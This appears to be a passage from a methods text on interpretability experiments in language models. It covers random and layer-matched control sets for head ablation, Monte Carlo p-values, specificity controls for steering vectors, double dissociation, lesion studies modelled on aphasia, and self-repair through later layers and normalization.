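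Chance seems to have had little effect on the order of the heads in Huang's data. The rank correlation between the 144 effects on the two halves was 0.974, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. A researcher can only check this by measuring the heads again on separate prompts. Both halves came from the same generator and had the same four-word format, so other text might produce a different order. Huang also tried only one random split.

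### Random and layer-matched control sets

Ranking heads by effect always produces a top five, so Huang compared the candidates with other sets of five heads. Each set's score is the average effect of zeroing each of its heads separately, measured on the held-out half. Huang did not zero the five heads together, so the score doesn't measure the effect of removing all five at once. Because all 144 separate effects were already computed, thousands of other sets could be scored quickly, without running the model again.

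For the first control, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five from all 144 heads. The second, stricter control also matched the candidates by layer, because early heads feed every later layer and ablating them might do more damage whatever the task. Each of its 1,000 sets contained three other heads from layer 0, one from layer 1 and one from layer 11, the same distribution as the five candidates.

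The layer-matched sets must exclude the candidates. If Huang had included them in the draw, about 68% of the sets would have contained at least one candidate, and the control would partly have measured the effect it was meant to be compared with. Huang also drew each layer's heads without replacement. Drawing a substitute for each candidate separately could have selected the same layer-0 head three times, leaving only three different heads in a set of five.

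Huang ran the same procedure on DistilGPT2, with these results in nats:

| Heads | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 0.412 (0.353 to 0.474) | 0.586 (0.511 to 0.661) |
| Random sets | 0.029 (−0.033 to 0.113) | 0.080 (−0.026 to 0.231) |
| Layer-matched sets | 0.051 (0.001 to 0.098) | 0.054 (−0.017 to 0.128) |

None of the 2,000 control sets for GPT-2 small did as much damage as the candidates, and the p-value was 0.001 for each control.

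The candidates' ranges, in the first row, are 95% confidence intervals, which Huang obtained by repeatedly resampling the prompts. They show the uncertainty in these five heads' average effect on prompts of this kind. The controls' ranges, in the other rows, run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the 1,000 sets and show how much sets of heads differ. A narrow confidence interval alone doesn't show that the candidates are unusual, since a random set measured on enough prompts would have one too.

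Huang's random control allowed candidates into its sets, and about 16% of the sets contain at least one. The average effect of a random set is close to the average over all 144 heads. The five candidates contribute 5 × 0.412 / 144 = 0.014 to that average, about half of the 0.029 in the table, so a typical other head did less damage than the random control suggests. Including the candidates doesn't weaken Huang's result, because it makes the test slightly harder to pass.

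The p-values are weaker evidence than they look because Huang chose the candidates for their large effects. If the differences between heads are consistent across prompts, the top five heads from one half of the prompts will almost always beat random sets on the other half, so passing the test mainly confirms that the ranking is repeatable. The size of the gap is more informative. The candidates' average effect was eight times that of heads from the same layers. The test is more demanding when researchers choose heads on other grounds, such as where the heads attend, because ablating those heads may do no damage.

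### Calculating the p-value

Let $B$ be the number of control sets and $k$ the number that score at least as high as the candidates. The Monte Carlo p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

If the candidates are no different from the control sets, they are one more random draw, and all $B+1$ sets are equally likely to occupy any place in the ranking. The chance that the candidates finish in the top $k+1$ places is then $(k+1)/(B+1)$. *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) also explains the added 1 as counting the observed result among the draws. The simpler formula $k/B$ would give zero whenever no control matched the candidates. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) rejects a p-value of zero because a finite number of draws can't establish that a result is impossible by chance.

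With $k = 0$ and $B = 1{,}000$, the formula gives 1/1,001, or about 0.001, the lowest value Huang's test could produce. A candidate effect ten times as large would have had the same p-value, so a report should also give the effect and the spread of the controls.

With too few control sets, even a large effect can't be statistically significant. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, studied a model that answers questions about images. They used 12 attention-based rankings to choose 12 sets of 100 heads, and tested each set by preventing its heads from attending to the image. With 20 layer-matched random sets for comparison, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. Testing 12 sets makes a false positive more likely, and their correction for this multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, which would make it 0.57. They therefore drew 250 controls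 for the two most promising sets. No control had as large an effect as either set, so the p-value was 1/251, or 0.004, and 0.048 after the correction. The p-value doesn't reflect the size of the two effects, which were 17 to 19 standard deviations above the controls' average.

A single random set is a poor control because random sets can differ widely in their effects. Kadir and Sonntag also measured how well they could steer the model's answers by forcing heads to attend to one part of an image. Individual layer-matched random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84 on a scale from −1 to 1. Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, steered audio models towards one speaker in a recording and compared five layer-matched random sets in each of two models. Their accuracies spanned 64 percentage points in one model and 2.5 in the other. With only one random set in the first model, the chosen heads could look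 much better or much worse than chance, depending on the draw. These were steering experiments, and random sets may vary less under ablation, but a researcher needs several draws to find out.

### Comparing copying with arithmetic

Ablating the candidate heads may affect copying more than ablating the controls does and still damage the model generally. To test for this, Huang measured the same heads' effects on 200 arithmetic prompts and subtracted them from the copying effects. For the candidates in GPT-2 small, the difference was 0.139 nats, so their effect on arithmetic was about 0.273 nats, two thirds as large as their effect on copying.

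Random sets had an average difference of 0.011 nats, with a range from −0.130 to 0.163, so 0.139 is within the normal spread. Of the 1,000 random sets, 77 had a difference at least as large, which gives a p-value of 0.078. Huang then repeated the experiment once with a larger sample of 500 prompts per task, having committed in advance to reporting the result. The candidates again beat both controls on copying, with p-values of 0.001, but the difference between the tasks fell to 0.056 nats and its p-value rose to 0.274.

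On DistilGPT2 the difference was 0.492 nats, compared with 0.023 for random sets (p = 0.001), so the candidates there did seem to matter more for copying than for arithmetic. But they are different heads in a different model, so this result doesn't support calling the five candidates in GPT-2 small copying heads. The test on GPT-2 small didn't find a difference, which doesn't support that label either, but doesn't rule out that the five heads have a special role in copying.

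The comparison with arithmetic is imperfect even when the metric is log-probability. The sums run from 2 to 40, so a model that gave each of these 39 answers the same probability would average −3.66 nats. GPT-2 small did worse, averaging −7.44, so there is little sign of an ability to add that ablation could damage. Ablation can still lower the log-probability, but the drop may only mean that the model now gives less probability to numbers after an equals sign.

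Changes in log-probability also aren't directly comparable between the two tasks. If an ablation lowers the correct answer's logit by 1 and changes no others, an answer that starts at 44% loses about 0.68 nats, while one that starts at 0.06% loses almost exactly 1. The same change in the logit therefore produces a larger drop on arithmetic, which can hide an effect that is really stronger on copying. General damage can cause the opposite error. If an ablation makes the model slightly less certain about everything, a likely answer usually becomes less probable, while a very unlikely one can become more probable. The ablation would then seem to harm copying and help arithmetic, although it affected nothing specific to either task. A better comparison task would be one that the model does about as confidently as it copies.

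Huang also compared this difference only with random sets, not with layer-matched ones. Four of the five candidates are in the first two layers, so their effects on the two tasks may differ simply as those of early heads typically do. Layer-matched sets would have tested this without further ablations, because Huang scores each set using only each head's separate effect on each task.

### Ablating growing numbers of heads

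In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) instead zeroed larger and larger sets of heads together. The models had to complete abstract patterns, such as choosing B after AAABAAA, where each letter stands for a word. The researchers ranked all the heads in each of 17 models by several scores. One estimated how much restoring a head's output on a corrupted prompt would raise the probability of the correct answer. Another measured how closely a head's outputs resembled brain recordings from people doing the same task. They then zeroed the top head, the top two, the top three, the top five and so on, and did the same with heads in random order.

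In Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads, accuracy started at 71.5%. Removing the 125 heads with the largest estimated effects brought it below 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options, and removing the top 800 brought it to zero. Across the 17 models, the largest gap between removing the top heads and removing random ones was 42.6 percentage points, when 12.5% of the heads were removed. For the heads most similar to the brain recordings, the largest gap was 12.8 points, when 24.5% were removed. The 42.6-point gap can't be explained by selecting and testing heads on the same data, because the effects were estimated on prompts without answer options and the ablations were tested on multiple-choice prompts.

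The random order matters most for another group, which Pinier and colleagues call novelty heads because they attend to the symbol that appears only once. Removing 800 of them from Llama-3.1-70B lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically brought it below 50%. The novelty heads therefore mattered less than average, though without the control the drop would have looked like evidence of a modest role in the task. A random set of 800 includes about one head in six, and so around 20 of the 125 whose removal does the most damage.

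As more heads are removed, random removal eventually ruins the model too, and all the curves meet once no heads are left. The gap between selected and random heads therefore depends on how many the researcher removes, and it shrinks at the right-hand end of the graph even if the selected heads are far more important. Which set matters more can also depend on whether the researcher measures accuracy or log-probability. In Llama-3.1-70B, zeroing 130 heads that attend to repeated symbols lowered accuracy by 5.5 points and log-probability by 0.059 nats. On average, zeroing random sets of 25 other heads lowered accuracy less (3.8 points) but log-probability more (0.090 nats).

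Pinier and colleagues used only five random orders per model. Even if a selected set did more damage than all five, the formula $(k+1)/(B+1)$ would give a p-value of 1/6, or 0.17, for that model. The evidence for the heads with large estimated effects is instead that removing them did more damage than random removal in all 17 models, although many of those models are closely related. The random sets contained the same number of heads as the selected ones but not the same mix of layers, so some of the difference in damage could reflect where the heads are in the model. Pinier and colleagues suggest using layer-matched controls to test this.

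## Testing whether the effect is specific

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, zeroed head 0.29 of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which lowered the log-probability of correct answers to simple sums by 0.877 nats. Comparing this head with random ones would probably make it look important for arithmetic. But zeroing it did almost the same damage, within 0.001 nats, on at least one other kind of question, so although the model needs this head, nothing suggests that the head does arithmetic.

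To exclude general damage, a control has to share more with the target than its layer or its number of heads. Each of the following controls excludes a different rival explanation:

| Control | Rival explanation it excludes |
|---|---|
| Other heads whose removal does as much damage overall | Losing any heads this important would hurt the task as much |
| A random direction, with a change of equal size | Any change this large would have the effect |
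| A random direction that disrupts unrelated text equally | Any change this disruptive would have the effect |
| A direction built from the same examples with shuffled labels | Any direction built from these examples in this way would have the effect |
| An activation from a prompt with the same answer but a different computation | The activation carries the answer or its context, and not the computation |

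### Heads that do equal damage

Quirke screened the heads of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates, clock times and, as a control, facts. A head's selectivity was the damage to the target task minus the largest damage to any other:

$$s_h = \Delta_{\text{target}}(h) - \max_{f \neq \text{target}} \Delta_f(h)$$

In Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing the five heads selected for clock times raised the loss by 1.875 nats on questions about clock times and by at most 0.486 nats on any other kind of question. Quirke chose these heads because they showed a large gap between the two, so the winner's curse probably inflates the gap a little.

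The gap can also depend on the metric. The five heads chosen for arithmetic in the same model looked selective by log-probability, with damage of 0.364 nats on sums and at most 0.051 elsewhere. When Quirke counted exact answers instead, the heads no longer looked selective, because ablation spoiled 11 of 120 sums (9.2%) and the loss on another task, mostly clock times, was 10.0%.

A damage-matched control avoids subtracting one task's score from another's. Ablating Huang's five candidate heads lowered the log-probability on copying by 0.41 nats, compared with 0.05 for heads from the same layers. Suppose it also lowered the log-probability on ordinary prose by 0.20 nats, compared with 0.02 for the other heads. Ablating the candidates would then be about eight times as harmful for copying and ten times as harmful for prose, so the large effect on copying would be expected. The right comparison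 is with sets of heads, perhaps more than five, whose ablation also lowers the log-probability on prose by 0.20 nats. If ablating those sets lowers it by about 0.4 nats on copying too, the candidates have no special connection with copying.

The match needs checking on new text, because a set chosen for its measured damage of close to 0.20 may have reached that figure partly because of the particular prompts. A top-ranked head's measured effect may depend on the prompts in the same way. The same kind of matching helps with backup heads, which the next section covers.

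### Directions of equal length

Most published work on specificity controls for directions concerns steering, in which researchers add a vector to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. In contrastive activation addition, they record the stream at one layer for pairs of answers, one that shows the behaviour ($h_i^+$) and one that doesn't ($h_i^-$). They average the differences and add the result, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

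$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h_i^+ - h_i^-), \qquad x' = x + \alpha v$$

The simplest control adds a random vector of the same length. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) used this control in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, a study of when Qwen3-4B declines to answer. They considered three reasons for declining: the question is ambiguous, concerns something fictional, or asks for something harmful. For each reason, they computed a direction from 64 pairs of prompts that differ only in the relevant phrase, such as "the film Casino Royale" and "the 2006 film Casino Royale". They tested it on 128 other pairs. In some middle layers, adding a vector of length 16 along the direction made the model decline more often, and subtracting it made the model decline less often.

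Random vectors of the same length produced no clear, systematic change. They were nearly perpendicular to the abstention directions, with cosines of about 0 ± 0.02 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction). Itai and colleagues ran this control once and the main experiment three times, and they judged the control from plotted curves. The result makes it unlikely that just any vector of length 16 would have the same effect, but it doesn't exclude general disruption, because two vectors of equal length can disrupt a model very differently.

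Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, explain why. For a small change of size $c$ along a unit vector $v$, the KL divergence between the intact and the altered predictions is roughly

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\, v^\top F v$$

where the matrix $F$, the Fisher information, describes how sensitive the predictions are to movement in each direction. If $v^\top F v$ is 0.2 for one vector and 0.002 for another, moving a distance of 1 gives a divergence of 0.1 for the first and 0.001 for the second. The second vector has to be ten times as long to be equally disruptive. A KL-matched control therefore adjusts the length of each random vector until it changes the predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the target vector does.

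### Three controls on the same steering vectors

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) applied three controls to contrastive activation addition in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The seven behaviours included flattering agreement with the user, refusal and inventing facts. Raj chose the layer and strength on one set of questions, then tested the resulting 109 settings unchanged on new two-answer questions. The gain is the change in one answer's probability, counted as positive when it moves in the intended direction.

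Raj drew 20 vectors of each control type for each setting. To shuffle the labels, Raj swapped the two members of each pair with probability one half before averaging. For the KL match, Raj used 48 prompts about the other six behaviours and accepted a random vector if its divergence was within 10% of the target's.

| Vector added | Average gain | Settings where the real vector beat the control's 97.5th percentile |
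|---|---|---|
| Real steering vector | 0.124 | |
| Random, equal length | 0.001 | 105 of 109 |
| Random, equal KL | 0.003 | 92 of 109 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 79 of 109 |

On average, all three controls appear to have little effect, but they differ in the last column. Matching the disruption is a stricter test than matching the length, and shuffling the labels is stricter still. In Llama 3.1, the real vector beat the shuffled ones in only 17 of 32 settings. Raj treats these counts as descriptive because each setting had only 20 draws. In Mistral, the search for a KL match also failed for 18% of the random vectors, so the remaining ones may not be typical.

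Luo and colleagues found shuffled labels harder to beat than random vectors. They steered Qwen3-14B away from agreeing with users who are wrong, and compared their steering vector with 320 vectors of each control type, all matched for KL divergence. The real vector changed the score, which is a difference between two logits, by 4.23. None of the random vectors changed it that much, but four of the shuffled-label vectors did. After correction for three comparisons, the p-value for the shuffled-label control was 0.016, above the threshold of 0.01 that they had set in advance.

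All four of those vectors had a cosine of at least 0.80 with the real one, so they were close to being the same vector. This is less of a coincidence than it seems. Suppose three pairs have the differences (1, 0), (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), whose average is (1, 0). Swapping the third pair turns its difference into (−1, 0.2), and the sum becomes (1, 0.4). Once rescaled to the usual length, that vector has a cosine of 0.93 with the original. Shuffling makes the average shorter, but the rescaling undoes this, and the direction hardly changes if the differences mostly lie along one line. More pairs don't solve the problem. With $d_i$ for the differences and $u$ for the unit vector along their average, the spread of the cosines is roughly

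$$A = \frac{\sqrt{\text{mean}_i\,(d_i \cdot u)^2}}{\sqrt{\text{mean}_i\,|d_i|^2}}$$

which doesn't depend on the number of pairs. In the Qwen experiment $A$ was 0.61, and the cosines had a standard deviation of 0.58, compared with 0.014 for random vectors. About a quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine of at least 0.5.

Failing to outperform shuffled vectors is therefore weak evidence against a direction. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting $A$ and the cosines alongside the p-value, which requires no further model runs. Their data also suggest that the steering vector is not unique. Across all the controls, vectors whose cosine with it was only about 0.3 had 73% of its effect.

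### What carries over to removing a direction

Steering tests sufficiency and ablation tests necessity, so Raj's gains don't predict the effect of an ablation. The reasoning behind the controls still applies to ablation, with some changes.

Size is harder to match. Removing a direction $r$ subtracts $(x \cdot r)\,r$, so the size of the change depends on how far the stream already extends along $r$. Along a random direction $g$ in a stream of 4,096 channels, that is typically about 1/64 of the stream's length. If the target direction accounts for a fifth of the length, removing it is a change about 13 times as large as removing a random direction, even though both vectors have length 1. A control of equal size subtracts the same amount along the random direction:

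$$x' = x - (x \cdot r)\,g$$

This tests whether a change that large is enough to cause the damage, though it no longer removes $g$. To match KL instead, the researcher can scale the subtracted term until both interventions produce the same KL divergence on unrelated text.

Shuffled labels are a more contaminated control for ablation than for steering. If a shuffled direction has cosine $c$ with the target direction, ablating it also removes about $c^2$ of the stream's component along the target, provided that the rest of the stream is unrelated to both directions. That is 81% for a cosine of 0.9 and 25% for a cosine of 0.5. In the Qwen experiment, about half of the shuffled directions would have removed at least a quarter of the target component. The sign of $c$ makes no difference in ablation, but a steering vector with a cosine of −0.9 pushes the behaviour the opposite way. This helps to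 explain why Raj's shuffled vectors average out to almost nothing.

General disruption doesn't average out when an intervention has only one direction. Raj steered each behaviour both up and down, so a random vector that always favours the same answer raises one gain and lowers the other. Luo and colleagues steered only one way, and their random vectors had 26.5% of the real vector's effect on average. An ablation also has only one direction, so its random controls will often have an average effect well above zero, and only the excess over that average needs explaining.

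### Side effects on other behaviour

An effect can be specific to one direction, meaning that ablating equally disruptive directions doesn't produce it, or to one behaviour, meaning that other behaviours stay the same, or both. The controls so far test only whether it is specific to one direction.

A list of unaffected benchmarks is evidence only about those benchmarks. When choosing the steering strength, Raj allowed a loss of at most 3 percentage points on three benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, but the same interventions did more harm on tests outside this set. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 6.6% on Wikipedia articles, and accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 10.2 points on average. The mathematics test had only 64 questions, however, and the loss was clear in 14 of the 56 cases considered individually.

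Itai and colleagues tested each of their directions on all three reasons for declining, and none was specific to one reason, although all had passed the random control. Subtracting the direction for ambiguous questions also made the model decline fewer questions about fictional things, though it hardly affected harmful requests. The other two directions each affected both of the remaining behaviours. In one example, the model originally asked for clarification about a made-up film character it didn't recognise. With the direction for harmful requests subtracted, it named an actress who doesn't exist. Itai and colleagues warn that trying to make a model less hesitant could weaken its refusal of harmful requests.

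Sometimes the most informative behaviour to test besides the target is its opposite. Luo and colleagues wanted their vector to make models correct users who are wrong, so they also tested it on users who were right. The score for contradicting mistaken users rose in all four combinations of model and measure, but the score for agreeing with correct users fell in three of them. In those cases, the model had probably become more inclined to disagree whether or not the user was right, which would have looked like success if they had tested only mistaken users.

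### The same answer from a different computation

Quirke tested a claim about a particular computation using controls that insert an activation from another prompt. The source prompt might ask what time it is some hours after a given time, while the target prompt asks what time it is some hours before. If a head carries the instruction to add, copying its output from the source to the target should push the model towards the answer it would get by adding the hours.

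Head 0.0 of Qwen2.5-7B was a good candidate because it ranked first for clock times and, after Quirke ablated it, restoring its output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage. Inserting its output from an addition prompt raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.209 nats. This does not show that the head transferred addition, because the log-probability rose by 1.338 nats when the source prompt required the same computation as the target. Impossible answers and answers in the wrong format also became more likely, so the head had evidently carried over much of the source prompt's context.

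In a same-answer control, the source prompt has the same answer as the target prompt but requires a different computation. For example, one may ask for a sum and the other for a product, with both equal to 9. If inserting the source prompt's activation has as much effect as the main intervention, the effect may come from the answer or from general context. Quirke used this control on part of the output of head 14.15, which seemed to carry the relation in questions such as "Which number is the largest?". Adding that part at a later layer raised the log-probability of the source's answer by 0.222 nats. Quirke reports that the same-answer controls could move the scores by a comparable amount, but gives no figure. On ten questions where the model was nearly undecided, the intervention changed no answers.

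About 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task went through the full test, and no head transferred its computation cleanly in any of them. The ablation results can still be right, because a head can be necessary for adding times without carrying a transferable instruction to add. But ablation alone doesn't show that the head selects addition.

### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists speak of a dissociation when damage impairs one ability and spares another. Suppose that ablating two sets of heads has these effects:

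| | Fall in copying accuracy | Fall in IOI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate set A | 40 points | 5 points |
| Ablate set B | 8 points | 35 points |

The first row alone is a single dissociation, which isn't enough to call set A the copying heads, because copying may be the more fragile task. Suppose every ablation adds noise to the whole model, and copying fails once the noise reaches 2 units while IOI fails only at 5. Ablating heads with no specific role in either task could then add 3 units of noise, which would ruin copying and spare IOI.

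The two rows together form a double dissociation, which the noise account can't explain. If the sets differed only in how much general damage they caused, the set that harmed copying more would harm IOI at least as much as the other set. But ablating set A harms copying more than ablating set B does, and harms IOI less.

This argument compares the numbers within each column, so the two tasks don't need a common scale. That would remove a difficulty in Huang's comparison of copying with arithmetic, but Huang had only the first row. Ablating a second set of heads, chosen for their effect on a comparable task, would supply the second row.

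Comparing more ablations across more tasks can also reveal a lack of specificity. Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues, in *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, chose a set of heads for each of eight tasks that involve finding facts in company reports, then measured how ablating each set affected all eight tasks. In each of three models, ablating the heads chosen for one task also impaired performance on many of the others. If each set had been tested only on its own task, all eight would have appeared specialised.

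A double dissociation rules out the explanation that the ablations differ only in how much damage they do, but it doesn't prove that each task has its own module. Some of Jonas and Kording's lesions disrupted one video game but not another, and other lesions did the reverse, although no transistor in the chip was built for a particular game. Plaut and Shallice showed in 1993 that graded damage to a neural network can produce double dissociations even when the network has no separate modules.

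### Lesions that imitate aphasia

Much of this reasoning comes from the study of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and ungrammatically but understand fairly well, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce both in two related models, OLMo and OLMoE. OLMo is dense, meaning it uses all its weights for every token. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has 64 separate MLPs, called experts, and a router picks 8 of them for each token.

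The researchers trained copies of each model on transcripts from patients with one syndrome or the other, and ranked the experts (in OLMo, the MLP neurons) by how strongly this training involved them. In the original models, they then overwrote the weights of up to 2% of these experts or neurons with random values, starting from the top of the ranking. They scored the models out of 100 on the text-based items of a clinical test. The intact models scored about 94 to 95, just above the cut-off of 93.8 for aphasia.

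Targeted lesions lowered the score more than random lesions of the same number of parts, which rules out the explanation that losing any 2% of the parts would lower it as much. But the parts most involved in learning patients' speech may be the ones the model needs for all language. A better control would be to lesion parts ranked in the same way on transcripts from healthy speakers. The random control is also weak in OLMoE, where an average expert handles only one token in eight, so a random lesion may hit experts that the model hardly uses on the test.

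In the dense model, the lesions for the two syndromes soon lowered the score by similar amounts. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesions did more damage, and the gap was widest at around 2%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the mixture-of-experts model separates the functions more, though they acknowledge that routing may be part of the reason. But both curves plot the total score, so a gap between them could just mean that one lesion was more severe. To show a dissociation, the Broca lesions would have to do more harm on one part of the test and the Wernicke lesions on another. The test had separate parts for speech, comprehension, repetition and naming, so this comparison is possible.

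Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) measured 21 symptoms separately in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*. They zeroed some or all of the weights in one matrix at a time, in five models with about a billion parameters, and had another language model label the symptoms in 112,426 outputs. Attention and MLP lesions did similar amounts of damage overall, with at least one symptom in 56.8% of outputs for attention and 59.4% for the MLP. The mix of symptoms differed by a distance of 3.7 percentage points over all 21 (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 5.7).

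They then checked whether severity explained this difference. The distance was 3.3 points between attention and MLP lesions matched on output length, and 4.6 points between those matched on number of symptoms. In two of the models, they also matched lesions on both KL divergence and the change in the final hidden state. The median distance between matched lesions was then 27 points, but this figure compares single lesions instead of averages over hundreds. Each lesion was tested on only 20 prompts, so two lesions that differed by one output in every symptom would already be 23 points apart. The 27-point figure needs a baseline, such as the distance between two attention lesions matched in the same way.

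The averaged results are good evidence that the two kinds of lesion differ in more than severity. They aren't a double dissociation, because MLP lesions produced more symptoms in all eight of the largest differences. The results also count against calling the models' impairment aphasia. Repetition loops appeared in 43% of the lesioned models' outputs and 11% of the human texts, which included some from healthy speakers. In a sample labelled by speech specialists, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical syndrome, and none of the 255 model texts did. Roll and colleagues found that some lesions resemble some syndromes more than others, so their findings qualify the earlier study without contradicting it outright.

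*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the crossed pattern. It used the activations of six models to predict brain scans of 112 people listening to a story in English, Chinese or French. Zeroing 1% of a core of weights that mattered for all three languages cut the accuracy of these predictions by 60%. It also raised one model's perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, when choosing tokens uniformly at random from its vocabulary would give about 150,000. A model that broken would probably lose any ability that depends on language, so the result is weak evidence about what the core does. Zeroing weights that mattered mainly for one language left the models largely working, and weakened the predictions selectively for native speakers of that language. Across the three lesions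 and three groups of listeners, the largest losses occurred where the lesion's language matched the listeners', and differences in difficulty between the languages can't explain that pattern.

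## How later parts of the model compensate

Ablating an important head may barely change the model's answer, because later parts of the model promote the answer more, or suppress it less, than they did in the intact run. Researchers call this self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

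Self-repair is $\Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$, where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the total change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect on that logit. Each change is the ablated value minus the intact one. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and its replacement adds nothing, so $\Delta\text{DE}$ is −0.5. If no later part of the model responded, the logit would fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

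The result can also be negative. For a head that was lowering the correct logit, a negative result indicates compensation, because ablating the head should raise the logit and compensation makes the rise smaller. For a helpful head, a negative result means that the logit has fallen by more than the head's direct effect, so the ablation has made later components work worse. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage. The formula would count the whole total effect of the previous-token head in the copying task as breakage, because that head has no direct effect on the answer. The formula suits heads that write directly to the answer, such as name-mover heads.

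### From IOI to ordinary text

Wang and colleagues discovered self-repair in 2022 while studying indirect object identification (IOI). When they ablated the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small, other heads, which they called backup name-mover heads, did more to copy the correct name into the output. They suspected that dropout was the cause, because randomly zeroing activations during training favours models with backup components. McGrath and colleagues then found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2.

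McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers at the last token of 1,209 prompts about facts, using activations from 15 other prompts as replacements each time. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because an ablation removes what a layer writes and may also break later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer and hardly changed the other attention layers. Several later MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle of the network, the attention and MLP responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention supplied more of the response when the ablated layer was early, and MLPs supplied almost all of it at layer 23 of 32.

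Ablating a component can leave the output unchanged for different reasons, as two toy models show. In the first, the component writes $x$ and a later part writes $-x$, whatever the value of $x$, so the component's contribution never reaches the output. In the second, the later part writes nothing while $x$ has its usual value, but supplies that value itself when $x$ is missing.

Rushing and Nanda studied single heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text instead of facts. They ran Pythia-1B and several other models on up to a million tokens of the Pile, a large collection of training text. A head has a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so they averaged over the 2% of tokens where that effect was highest. Many heads in the later layers had positive self-repair, but it was usually far from complete. It also varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes exceeded the head's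 direct effect, so that ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. For head 20.14 in Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token gave almost no information about the total effect. An average such as 70% therefore can't be used to correct the result of one ablation on one prompt.

### Normalization

Heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed self-repair. In Pythia models, the attention and MLP parts of a layer run in parallel on the same input, so the compensation must happen in the only steps after the last attention layer, the final normalization and the unembedding.

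Let $r$ be the final stream, $\Delta h$ the change in the head's output and $L$ the direction that the unembedding reads for the correct token. The normalization divides by $S$ in the intact run and by $S'$ in the ablated one. The ablated logit is then

$$\text{logit}' = \frac{(r + \Delta h)\cdot L}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\,(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE})$$

and subtracting the intact logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

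$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

The logits are shifted so that their average over the vocabulary is zero. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and $S/S'$, the ratio of the final LayerNorm scale before ablation to the scale after it, is 1.02. Rescaling the original logit adds 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, and the rescaled loss of the direct effect subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so 0.19 counts as self-repair even though no later attention head or MLP layer has responded. If the ablation instead reduces the norm of the residual stream by 5%, the ablated logit is 9.5 / 0.95 = 10, and the self-repair is complete.

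The same factor multiplies every other logit. If the wrong name has a logit of 8, it gains 0.16 from the first term while the correct name gains 0.2, so the gap grows by only 0.04. A researcher who measures the logit difference will therefore see much less of this repair than one who measures the correct logit alone.

Repair requires $S'$ to be smaller than $S$, which happens when the ablation shortens the residual stream vector. This is common because a head's output often points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream, especially when several components are predicting the same token. Rushing and Nanda measured $S/S'$ for head 11.2 of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. The ratio exceeded one on 90.66% of those tokens with resampling, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zeroing. That order makes sense, since resampling replaces the removed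 vector with one of ordinary length, while zeroing replaces it with nothing. For another last-layer head, zeroing often raised the correct logit even where the head had been helping. For some heads in GPT-2 small, the three methods differed little.

Across several models, the repair from normalization averaged roughly 30% of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% before averaging because the uncapped percentages were too extreme. They also describe the figure as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

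The share of compensation that comes from normalization depends on the intervention. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) attributes at most 4.5% of the compensation it checked to normalization. In its main experiment, a neuron's value was replaced with its value on a paired prompt that has the opposite answer. This swap doesn't necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream, so the result is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's.

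### Components that stop erasing

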